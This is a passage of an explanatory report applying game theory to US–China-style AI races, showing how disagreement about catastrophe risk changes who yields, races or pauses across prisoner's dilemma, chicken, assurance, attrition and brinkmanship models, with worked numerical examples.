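# Game-theoretic models of AI races and deterrence when rivals disagree about catastrophe risk

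## What is the race, and what do the rivals disagree about?

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to be first to build artificial intelligence far more capable than today's. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could substitute for human thinking on most tasks that matter to an economy or an army. The winner might gain markets, military strength and influence over technical standards. But many researchers think developers could lose control of such a system, causing a disaster that would harm everyone, including the winner. Economists and political scientists analyse these benefits and risks with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what another party does.

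The best-known formal models of the race assume that the racers agree on how dangerous it is, but real rivals may disagree. Looking at the same technology, one government may put the chance of catastrophe at almost one in three while another puts it at one in twenty. A gap of that size could decide which side gives way and which has more bargaining power, and it could speed the race up or slow it down. It also leaves outsiders with no agreed estimate of the risk to use in judging the outcome.

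### Players, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game has players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. When the outcome is uncertain, a player's expected payoff is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. For instance, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of +1 and a 10 per cent chance of −10 has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 1, or −0.1.

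A choice is dominant if it is best for a player whatever the rival does. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Equilibria are stable, but they need not be good for either player. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal is dominant for each suspect, so both betray, although both would have done better if both had stayed silent.

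### The basic game

The simplest model of the race has two players. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race, which means developing advanced AI at full speed, or to hold back. A player who holds back while the rival races is said to yield. The value of winning is v, the loss from losing is l, and the harm from catastrophe is c. A catastrophe is a loss of control over AI that ruins both sides, whichever side caused it. Its probability is p if both sides race and q if only one does.

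If both sides hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one races, the technology stays under control with probability 1 − q, in which case the racer gains v and the other side loses l. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and both lose c. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each side's average payoff without a catastrophe is (v − l)/2. One player's expected payoffs are therefore as follows.

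| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −(1 − q)l − qc |
| **Player races** | (1 − q)v − qc | (1 − p)(v − l)/2 − pc |

Each player uses its own beliefs for p and q, so two players can agree on how much victory is worth and how bad a catastrophe would be, yet calculate different expected payoffs. The true probability of catastrophe affects the outcome but not their choices. These beliefs are also distinct from risk attitude, which is how willing a player is to take a gamble whose probabilities it accepts.

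In the game, development costs nothing, neither side has a head start, and there is no middle speed between racing and holding back. Even with these simplifications, the game produces several quite different strategic situations.

### Prisoner's dilemma, chicken and assurance

Each player decides whether to race by making two comparisons. If the rival holds back, racing is better when (1 − q)v − qc > 0, or equivalently when q < v/(v + c). If the rival races, racing is better when (1 − p)(v − l)/2 − pc > −(1 − q)l − qc. Each condition may or may not hold, which gives four possible cases.

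| Best answer to a rival that holds back | Best answer to a rival that races | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Race | Hold back | Chicken |
| Hold back | Race | Assurance game |
| Hold back | Hold back | Holding back is dominant |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is dominant, so both sides race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. That last condition, which is part of the definition, holds whenever v equals l and p is above zero. If the gain from winning is much larger than the loss from losing, and p is tiny, a player may prefer the race to mutual restraint, and the game is then not a prisoner's dilemma.

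The game of Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other until one swerves. Each side wants to race if the other yields, and to yield if the other races. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one side races and the other yields, and each side prefers the equilibrium in which it races.

In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, but both players prefer mutual restraint. They may still race if they doubt each other, because holding back while the other side races leaves a player worse off than racing too. Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game", and many writers call it a "stag hunt".

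The names "chicken" and "prisoner's dilemma" properly apply to games in which both players rank the outcomes alike. If players hold different beliefs, one may rank the outcomes as in chicken while the other ranks them as in the prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium may then differ from what we would expect in either game.

### Does yielding avert the danger?

How fear of catastrophe affects the game depends on the relation between p and q, as two extreme cases show. In Case 1, catastrophe can happen only if both sides race, so q = 0 and yielding averts the danger. This fits a danger that comes from rivalry itself, as when two developers in a close race skip tests that either would have run without a competitor. In Case 2, a lone racer is as dangerous as two, so q = p and yielding does not avert the danger. This fits a technology that nobody yet knows how to control.

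In Case 1, a lone racer runs no risk and collects v. A player therefore always does better by racing when its rival holds back, so an assurance game cannot arise. A player's belief p about the risk of catastrophe affects its choice only when the rival races. If p is above (v + l)/(2c + v − l), the player prefers to hold back and lose. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when both players' beliefs are below this threshold and chicken when both are above it.

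In Case 2 the danger is present as soon as one side races. A player facing a racer has the same expected damage, pc, whether it races or holds back, but holding back also loses it the race. Racing is therefore always the best answer to racing, and chicken cannot arise. Fear changes a player's choice only when the rival holds back, in which case a player whose p is above v/(v + c) prefers to hold back too. Low beliefs again give a prisoner's dilemma, but high beliefs now give an assurance game.

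The same increase in fear affects a player's conduct differently in the two cases. In Case 1 a frightened player can make itself safe by accepting defeat, but in Case 2 the danger would remain even if it did. Questions about leverage, deterrence, treaties or persuasion all involve what a frightened player does when its rival goes ahead, so their answers tend to differ between the cases. Real races presumably lie between these extremes, with a lone racer less dangerous than two but not safe.

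### The standing example

In an illustrative example, winning is worth +1, losing −1 and catastrophe −10. State A believes that p = 0.30, and state B believes that p = 0.05. Each knows the other's figure but keeps its own. This departs from the common prior, game theory's usual assumption that rational players start from the same probability. The numbers are not estimates, and the payoffs and thresholds below are this report's own calculations from the formulas above.

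The gain from winning equals the loss from losing, so (v − l)/2 is zero. When both states race, each one's expected payoff is therefore just the damage it expects from catastrophe, which is −3 for A and −0.5 for B. In Case 1, the other payoffs include no risk of catastrophe.

| Case 1 (q = 0) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −1, B: +1 |
| **A races** | A: +1, B: −1 | A: −3, B: −0.5 |

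In Case 2, the risk of catastrophe is just as high when only one side races. If A races alone, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. If A yields to B, its expected payoff is 0.7 × (−1) − 0.3 × 10 = −3.7. Under B's belief about the risk, the same calculations give B 0.45 for racing alone and −1.45 for yielding.

| Case 2 (q = p) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3.7, B: +0.45 |
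| **A races** | A: −2.3, B: −1.45 | A: −3, B: −0.5 |

Each cell in these tables holds two numbers, one based on A's beliefs and the other on B's. When both race, A expects six times as much damage as B does, although both are in the same situation.

State B ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma in both cases. State A ranks them as in chicken in Case 1 and as in an assurance game in Case 2. A state's ranking stops being a prisoner's dilemma when its estimate of the catastrophe risk exceeds 0.10 in Case 1 or 1/11 (about 0.09) in Case 2. A's estimate of 0.30 and B's of 0.05 fall on opposite sides of both thresholds, which matters more than the size of the gap between them. If A's estimate rose to 0.60, A would still be playing the same kind of game in each case. If both states instead valued catastrophe at −100, the thresholds would fall to about 0.01, and B would be playing the same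 kind of game as A.

With A's p fixed at 0.30, A's game changes type twice as q rises from zero. It is chicken up to about 0.09 and an assurance game above about 0.22. In between, holding back is dominant for A, because racing alone is too dangerous and a second racer would add enough danger that A would not join a race B had started. B's game stays a prisoner's dilemma for every q from zero up to B's own p.

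### Models in which the racers agree about the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented the first formal model of an AI race. A journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) followed in *AI & Society*. In the model, racing is a given, and each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between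 teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The states in the standing example have an enmity of 2/11, or about 0.18 (own calculation), because both consider defeat much closer to victory than to catastrophe.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team slightly reduces its safety level s, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s times its enmity e. The reduction also makes disaster slightly more likely in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. More teams or more enmity raise the danger, while a higher μ lowers it because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

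Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that letting teams learn about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the probability of disaster is one half if nobody knows any team's capability, and two thirds if each team knows its own or if all capabilities are public (own calculation from their formulas). At half that enmity, the probability is 0 if nobody knows anything, 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, while a leader cuts corners when capabilities are public and a rival is close behind.

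All this knowledge is about who is ahead. Every team in the model already knows exactly how much danger a given level of precaution brings, and they all agree on it. The danger comes entirely from competition, because a team with no rival would choose complete safety. In that respect the model is close to Case 1.

In their 2019 research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts suggested that teams may hold different, perhaps biased, beliefs about the risk and may also differ in how risk-averse they are. They expected a belief that the risk is low to lead to more omitted safety measures, and a belief that it is high to lead to overregulation and needless obstruction. They left these ideas for future models to develop, and did not say how a team with one belief should respond to a team with the other.

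Abraham and colleagues built a model much closer to the basic game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff F, the other receives S, and both bear a cost k if either accelerates (their report uses A, B and c, which would clash with the notation above). If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

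Once the rival accelerates, a country bears the cost k whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too. If the rival stays at baseline pace, accelerating raises the country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(F − S) but creates the cost k. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds k and a coordination game if k exceeds the gain. In the coordination game, mutual restraint is as stable as mutual acceleration and better for both countries. For example, if F = 10, S = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma at k = 1 and a coordination game at k = 3 (own calculation).

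Chicken almost never arises in this model. Abraham and colleagues show that it occurs only if a baseline country is more likely to win and either the follower's payoff exceeds the leader's or the cost of acceleration is negative. They call these conditions generally unrealistic for AGI. This result assumes that one accelerating country is enough to create the whole cost (Case 2). They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries made catastrophe more likely than one. In the basic game, dropping that assumption is what makes chicken possible, so its near-absence from their model is weak evidence that real rivals will never face it.

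They also acknowledge assuming that both countries perceive the benefits and risks alike, and they list differing perceptions among the extensions still to make. Their policy discussion describes two cases. If both countries think the prize outweighs the risk, they are in a dilemma, and if both think the opposite, they have reason to cooperate. But if k is the probability of disaster multiplied by the damage, countries with different beliefs have different values of k. In the numerical example, neither case applies when one country puts k at 1 and its rival puts it at 3.

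Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and ordinary AI progress brings some return in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development brings high returns in the interim and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because each country has more to lose if restraint breaks down. A later model, summarised in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, adds cheating and verification. In that model, fear partly deters a state that expects to suffer from a catastrophe it might cause, but only detection can deter defections aimed purely at arriving first. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish a defector.

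Analysts using game theory disagree about which game describes the AI race. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore wrote that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in an essay quoted by CBS News in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (September 2026). Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides sabotage each other and finds that adding existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. Some of this disagreement may come from different estimates of p. In Case 2 of the basic game, an analyst with a low estimate should see a prisoner's dilemma, while one with a high estimate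 should see an assurance game. The governments they advise could split in the same way.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Public statements from 2026 make such a split between governments plausible but fall well short of proving it. In September President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy" and said that whoever wins AI wins, CBS News reported. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but allowed that it had "some bad elements", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Chinese leaders spoke openly of losing control. Premier Li Qiang warned in June of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos*. In July Xi Jinping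 told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain under human control, according to ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). After the two presidents met in September, the Chinese account affirmed the need for human control, while the American account announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). But leaders also use speeches to gain an advantage. A government that believes it is ahead has reason to play the danger down, and one that fears falling behind has reason to talk it up. The governments' conduct doesn't neatly match their speeches either. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing has rejected calls to slow development, which it sees as an American bid for dominance, and that Washington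 does regard AI as risky but puts competition with China first. A government with Washington's priorities may hold the same p as its rival and simply attach more weight to losing, so these statements don't establish which country, if either, resembles state A.

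## Who yields when one side fears catastrophe more?

In Case 1, where catastrophe can happen only if both sides race, the running example has exactly one equilibrium, in which the state that fears catastrophe more yields. State B, which puts the risk at 0.05, races whatever A does, because it expects to lose only 0.5 in a joint race, compared with 1 from yielding. A knows B's estimate and can predict that B will race. A expects to lose 3 if it races too but only 1 if it yields, so it yields and B wins unopposed.

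A pays for this outcome, but it is a safe one. If A shared B's belief, both states would race and both would run the risk, whatever its true size. In Case 1 a single frightened state is enough to remove the danger. (In Case 2 yielding would leave the danger in place, and A would race against B despite its fear.)

When victory and defeat matter equally (v = l), the Case 1 threshold simplifies to v/c, or 0.10 in the example. Beliefs of 0.11 and 0.09 fall on either side of it, so they would produce the same outcome as 0.30 and 0.05.

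A also needs to predict B's choice fairly well. A would race if it thought B was less than one-third likely to race (own calculation), so if it mistook a bold rival for a timid one, both could end up racing.

### When both sides are frightened enough to yield

Suppose B raises its estimate to 0.20 while A stays at 0.30. B now expects to lose 2 in a joint race, so both states are playing chicken and either may be the one to yield. A still fears catastrophe more, but the definition of an equilibrium does not favour the outcome in which A yields.

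The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each state races with some probability. A state will randomize only if racing and holding back have the same expected payoff. If A races with probability a, B expects (1 − a) − 2a from racing and −a from holding back, which are equal when a is 1/2. If B races with probability b, A expects (1 − b) − 3b from racing and −b from holding back, which are equal when b is 1/3. The more fearful state, A, therefore races more often. It wins unopposed in a third of cases, twice as often as B, and both states race in a sixth of cases (own calculation).

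This happens because each side's probability of racing depends on the other side's payoffs. With v = l, A's probability of racing is v/c divided by B's estimate of the catastrophe risk, and A's own estimate does not affect it. Because A fears a collision more, a smaller chance that B will race is enough to leave A indifferent between racing and yielding. B fears a collision less, so A must race more often to leave B indifferent. If A's estimate doubled to 0.60, A would still race half the time, while B's probability of racing would fall from one third to one sixth.

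The arithmetic is correct, but it is hard to believe that states would behave this way. A is indifferent between its choices, so it has no reason to race with probability 1/2 rather than any other. If A expects B to race slightly more than a third of the time, A strictly prefers to hold back, which gives B a reason to race for certain. Near the threshold, a change in B's estimate too small to measure would also reverse A's behavior. When B's estimate is 0.101, A races with probability 0.99, but when it is 0.099, racing is dominant for B and A never races (own calculation).

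One can read the probabilities as each side's uncertainty about the other rather than as coin tosses. That answers the complaint about A's indifference but not the other two. A simpler comparison gives the opposite result. A will race only if it thinks the chance of B racing is below one third, while B will race if it thinks the chance of A racing is below one half. If each side put the chance of the other racing at, say, 40 per cent, A would yield and B would race.

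### Wars of attrition

Economists and biologists know the same paradox from the war of attrition, in which two rivals suffer continuing losses until one quits and the other takes the prize. In an example from Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004), each player loses 1 per unit of time while fighting, and the prize is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other. In the mixed equilibrium, the player who values the prize at 5 quits at half the rate of its rival and wins two times out of three. Levin finds this strange and suggests that a more realistic equilibrium may be for the player who values the prize less to drop out immediately.

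An AI race resembles this contest if the danger builds up over time. Suppose that each month of joint racing carries a risk of catastrophe that A puts at 3 per cent and B at 2 per cent, the same ratio as 0.30 to 0.20. A state that quits gets −1 and one that outlasts its rival gets +1, a difference of 2. Catastrophe is 9 worse than quitting, so the expected loss from a month of racing is 0.27 for A and 0.18 for B. A will stay in the race only if B quits at a rate of at least 13.5 per cent a month, while B's threshold for A is 9 per cent. In the mixed equilibrium, each side quits at the minimum rate that keeps the other in the race. B therefore quits faster, and A outlasts it 60 per cent of the time if no catastrophe occurs first (own calculation).

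The models so far assume that each player knows how strong the other is. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) studied animals that know how much they value some food or territory but not how much a rival does. They found a continuum of equilibria. In some, one group fights hard while the other almost always gives up quickly, even when the groups differ only in a visible trait, such as colour or age, that doesn't affect the payoffs. If states behaved this way, habit or history could determine who yields, and the bolder state might be the one that usually does.

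Nalebuff and Riley showed that a small change to the model leaves only one equilibrium. They supposed that an animal has some probability of becoming enraged and never giving in. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, reached a similar result for two firms losing money in a market that may be too small for both. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and the longer the rival stays, the lower its costs probably are. The equilibrium is unique because there is some chance that the rival's costs are low enough for it to stay forever.

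The assumption that a rival might never yield suits an AI race fairly well. In the basic game, a state that puts the risk of catastrophe below 0.10 would race to the end whatever its rival did, because the race ends when somebody builds the technology and each side has an even chance of being first. A can therefore worry that B will never yield without thinking B irrational, if A is unsure whether B puts the risk at 0.20 or 0.05.

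A unique equilibrium need not favour the stronger side. In Nalebuff and Riley's model, for instance, two groups with the same distribution of strength behave alike. But Levin's notes include a version with unequal players in which each has a small chance of being a type that never quits. The weaker player then drops out at the very start with positive probability. Under his formula, A, the more fearful state in the monthly race above, is more likely to yield immediately when that chance is smaller. The probability that A does so is 0.63 if each state has a 5 per cent chance of never quitting, 0.78 if the chance is 1 per cent, and 0.90 if it is 0.1 per cent (own calculation).

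As the race continues, ordinary players drop out, and each side grows more convinced that its rival is the kind that never quits. An ordinary B has to quit at the faster rate to keep A in the race, so A becomes convinced sooner that a B still racing will never quit. If each side initially sees a 1 per cent chance that its rival will never quit, then after about 34 months only a B that never quits would still be racing, and an ordinary A would have no reason to go on. Because A quits more slowly, it would need 51 months to establish the same reputation. The two can run out of ordinary players at the same moment only if an ordinary A usually quits at the outset. If A is still racing after that, B's estimate of the chance that A will never quit jumps from 1 per cent to 4.6 per cent, which is just enough for A's reputation to catch up with B's by month 34 (own calculation).

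Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, extended this reasoning to players who do not know how much their rivals value the prize. He removed the surplus equilibria in three ways: by giving each player a small chance of being unable to quit, by making a winner's losses depend partly on how long it had planned to fight, and by setting a distant time limit after which the winner is chosen at random. In each version, as the modification becomes very small, the player whom others perceive as weaker almost always exits at once, even if it values the prize more.

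In a race, a state's reputation for fear would then matter more than how afraid it actually was. A state with many worried scientists and a record of calling for restraint might have to yield to a rival whose leaders were privately just as worried. Each government would also have a reason to sound less worried than it was. However, Myatt's measure of strength gives great weight to extreme cases. B counts as stronger if the ratio of B's chance of meeting a standard of determination to A's chance grows without limit as the standard rises, so the average level of fear on each side is not enough to determine which is stronger. Myatt also found that the weaker player leaves quickly rather than instantly when the modification is not negligible, and that some fighting occurs when the players look nearly alike.

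These models make the equilibrium in which A yields more credible than the mixed one, but they do not easily explain a long contest. Myatt concludes that the war of attrition cannot by itself account for delay, since the war should end as soon as it begins. In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China were both still developing advanced AI rapidly. If the theory is right, they are probably not in Case 1 with both governments afraid enough to yield and one plainly more afraid. Either both governments put the danger below their thresholds, or they look about equally determined, or they think stopping alone would not make them safe.

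### Brinkmanship

In the simplest wars of attrition, each side's losses build up at a fixed pace while it stays in. In brinkmanship, the rivals control the pace because each can deliberately increase the danger. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, used brinkmanship to explain how a country could threaten a disaster that would destroy it too. Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war on purpose, but a country can credibly take a step that has a small chance of starting one by accident. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely.

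A crisis of this kind proceeds in steps. One side does something that creates a risk neither side fully controls. The other can concede, or respond with a step of its own that adds to the danger. Each step adds little enough risk to be worth taking if it has a fair chance of making the rival back down. The crisis ends when one side finds the next step too dangerous, or when the catastrophe happens. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 this way, as a dynamic game of chicken.

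How far a side will go depends on its critical risk, which is the highest probability of disaster, or of the rival carrying out a threat, that it will accept rather than give in. The idea is usually credited to Daniel Ellsberg. In the running example, a state that concedes gets −1, while a state that stands firm gets +1 if the rival backs down and −pc if the rival races. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as the probability that the rival races is below (v + l)/(v + pc), which here equals 2/(1 + 10p). The critical risk is 1/2 for A, which estimates p at 0.30, and 2/3 for a B that estimates it at 0.20. For a B that estimates it at 0.05, the formula gives 1.33, which is above 1, so no threat to race can make that B give in (own calculation). These figures are higher than the break-even points of one third and one half in the simultaneous game because conceding here means certain defeat, whereas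 a state that held back in that game might have found its rival holding back too.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture from 1959, describes a threat as a game with two players. The victim can comply or resist, and if it resists, the threatener can accept this or punish it. Threats are implausible by default because carrying them out hurts the threatener. Ellsberg lists four ways to overcome this: a threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. A state B that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.05 needs none of them. It would race even if A raced, so its threat to race is an accurate forecast. B needs to persuade A that it will race only if it puts the risk at 0.20, because then B too would rather yield than have both sides race.

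If both sides knew each other's critical risk, the side with the lower critical risk would give way immediately and the crisis would hardly begin, but real governments have to guess. Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* gave critical risk and resolve a game-theoretic basis by modelling a nuclear crisis as sequential bargaining with incomplete information. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) then analysed a crisis in which each state is unsure of the other's resolve. Powell found that the more resolute state may not win, and that greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail and lower its expected payoff.

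The mixed equilibrium above shows how this can happen. When B's belief falls from 0.20 to 0.15, B becomes bolder, and A's probability of racing must rise from 1/2 to 2/3 to keep B indifferent. B's own probability of racing does not change, so B wins unopposed less often (own calculation). Powell obtained a similar result in a richer model, where uncertainty about the rival gives each side a reason to be unpredictable. That similarity weakens the case for dismissing the paradox as a defect of the mixed equilibrium. The fearful side may yield when its fear is obvious and the doubts are small, as in Myatt's model, but have a real chance of prevailing when neither side can read the other.

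Powell also found that reducing misperception can destabilise a crisis, so better intelligence about a rival's fears would not necessarily make a race safer. He also found that crises are less likely when the conflict of interest is severe.

In the usual account of brinkmanship in these crises, both sides roughly agree on how dangerous a step is but differ in how much danger they will accept. In a race where the rivals disagree about the risk, they disagree about how dangerous the step itself is. Suppose that state B cancels a round of safety testing, which B thinks adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe in a joint race and A thinks adds 6. If both assign catastrophe a loss of 10, the step adds 0.1 to B's expected loss and 0.6 to A's, each by its own estimate. If A took the same step in reply, it would add another 0.6 to its own expected loss but only 0.1 to B's (own calculation).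 The pessimist therefore expects to lose more from brinkmanship than the optimist does, even if both consider catastrophe equally terrible.

In an AI race, going faster improves the chance of winning as well as frightening the rival. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, comes closer to this situation by adding a trade-off between power and risk to his model of nuclear crises. In that model, a challenger uses less military power the more likely the balance of resolve is to favour the defender. By analogy, a state that expects a bolder rival might slow down instead of stopping, an option the basic game leaves out.

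Kluth argues that chicken fits the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma does, but he also compares self-improving AI systems to matches that make sparks by themselves. If that comparison holds, either person in the room could burn even if the other did nothing, which is closer to Case 2, where chicken cannot arise.

### Four strategic worlds

A model between Case 1 and Case 2 supports a more cautious answer. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in a state's own interest to impose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. If a racing state wins, its system stays under control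 with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85 based on surveys of researchers. If a pausing state wins, there is no catastrophe. Racing makes a state faster. When technological uncertainty, σ, is low, a small advantage in speed or capability almost guarantees victory.

The analysis produces four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, as in an assurance game. In Subversion, the leading state pauses, while the trailing state sees a chance to overtake it and races.

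Each state has two thresholds for C. Above one of them it will pause if the rival pauses, and above the other it will pause even if the rival races. Let g = (1 − s)/σ, which represents the speed gained by racing, and let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. The thresholds are then

- W(1 − e^(−g))L/(1 − s) − 1 if the rival pauses, and
- sW(e^g − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1 if the rival races.

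The following values come from these formulas with s = 0.85 (own calculation).

| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capability, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal capability, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal capability, W = 0.7, σ = 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Leader with a 70% chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
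| Laggard with a 30% chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 1.46 | 3.43 |

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same cost, C. They leave differing beliefs about this cost to future work. They conjecture only that these beliefs, and what each state knows about the other's, will affect whether a moratorium is rational. But a state's thresholds depend on its own C, so one can give the two states different values and examine the effect.

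With equal capability, W = 1 and σ = 0.2, suppose that A puts the cost at 3 and B puts it at 0.5. A then pauses and B races regardless of what the other does. This resembles Subversion, but it results from a difference in fear rather than capability. If A instead puts the cost at 1.5, still three times B's estimate, A would pause if B did. But B races, and A would pause against a racing rival only if it put the cost above 2.16, so both race (own calculation).

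Unlike yielding in Case 1, pausing alone brings only partial safety in this model. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if both states race and about 10 per cent if one of two equally capable states races alone (own calculation). But a state gives up less by pausing than by yielding in the basic game, because a pausing state continues to develop AI carefully and still wins about 32 per cent of the time against an equally capable racer (own calculation).

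The outcome also depends on the other parameters. If σ is 0.1, speed matters so much that A will not pause alone even at a cost of 3, and both states race. If σ stays at 0.2 but the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, both states pause at costs of 1.5 and 0.5. A's cost is then high enough for it to pause whatever B does, and B, which would have raced for a larger advantage, also prefers to pause. Reducing the winner's advantage can therefore have the same effect as making the bolder side more afraid of catastrophe.

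The outcome also depends on which state is ahead. Suppose that W = 1 and σ = 0.2 again, and that the leader would win 70 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. If the fearful state, with a cost of 3, is the leader, it pauses and the bold laggard races. If the fearful state is the laggard, each will pause if the other does and race if the other races, so they are in the world of Trust (own calculation). The bold leader is willing to pause if its rival does because it will probably win anyway.

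Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see the loss of control as harmful. They point to a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since. But the polls they cite cover only Americans, and the argument holds only if the perceived harm rises on both sides. If two equally capable states were racing and A's estimate of the harm rose from 1.5 to 3 while B's stayed at 0.5, only A would pause.

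## When does greater fear make a state race harder?

In Case 2, where one state racing is as dangerous as both racing, the same disagreement that made state A yield in Case 1 leads both states to race. A would hold back if B did, but B races whatever A does. Given that, A expects a payoff of −3 from racing and −3.7 from yielding.

Once B is racing, A's fear of catastrophe only slightly weakens its incentive to race. Racing gives A −3 instead of −3.7, a margin of (1 − p)(v + l)/2. This is the value of an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat, multiplied by the probability that no catastrophe occurs. The harm c does not appear in the formula, so the margin would still be 0.7 if A valued catastrophe at −1,000. A higher p reduces the margin slightly, because A is less likely to survive to enjoy a victory. At B's estimate of p = 0.05, the margin would be 0.95.

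Fear matters more if A is unsure what B will do. If A's p is 0.30, it prefers to hold back when it thinks there is at least a 23 per cent chance that B will too. If A's p were 0.60, a 7 per cent chance would be enough (own calculation). So in the basic game, greater fear never makes A keener to race.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, uses almost the same game. It justifies Case 2 by assuming that the first superintelligence could stop any later one, so that only the winner's system matters. The threshold between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game is the same as in the basic game. It doesn't depend on how bad defeat would be, and it is a 10 per cent risk if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. However, the post assumes that both players estimate the same risk. If their estimates differ, one rival below the threshold is enough to start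 the race.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two states that each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader I, and a safe system is worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. The probability that the system is safe is π, and a catastrophe costs each state D. Time spent on safety research raises π towards 1, at a rate λ, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the length of the research. In Tan's notation, the payoffs are

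- L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I for the leader, and
- F = SπV − (1 − π)D for the follower.

The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both the payoff from leading, L, and the payoff from following, F. It therefore cancels when a state compares the two, leaving L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following once V exceeds the preemption threshold, V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the size of D.

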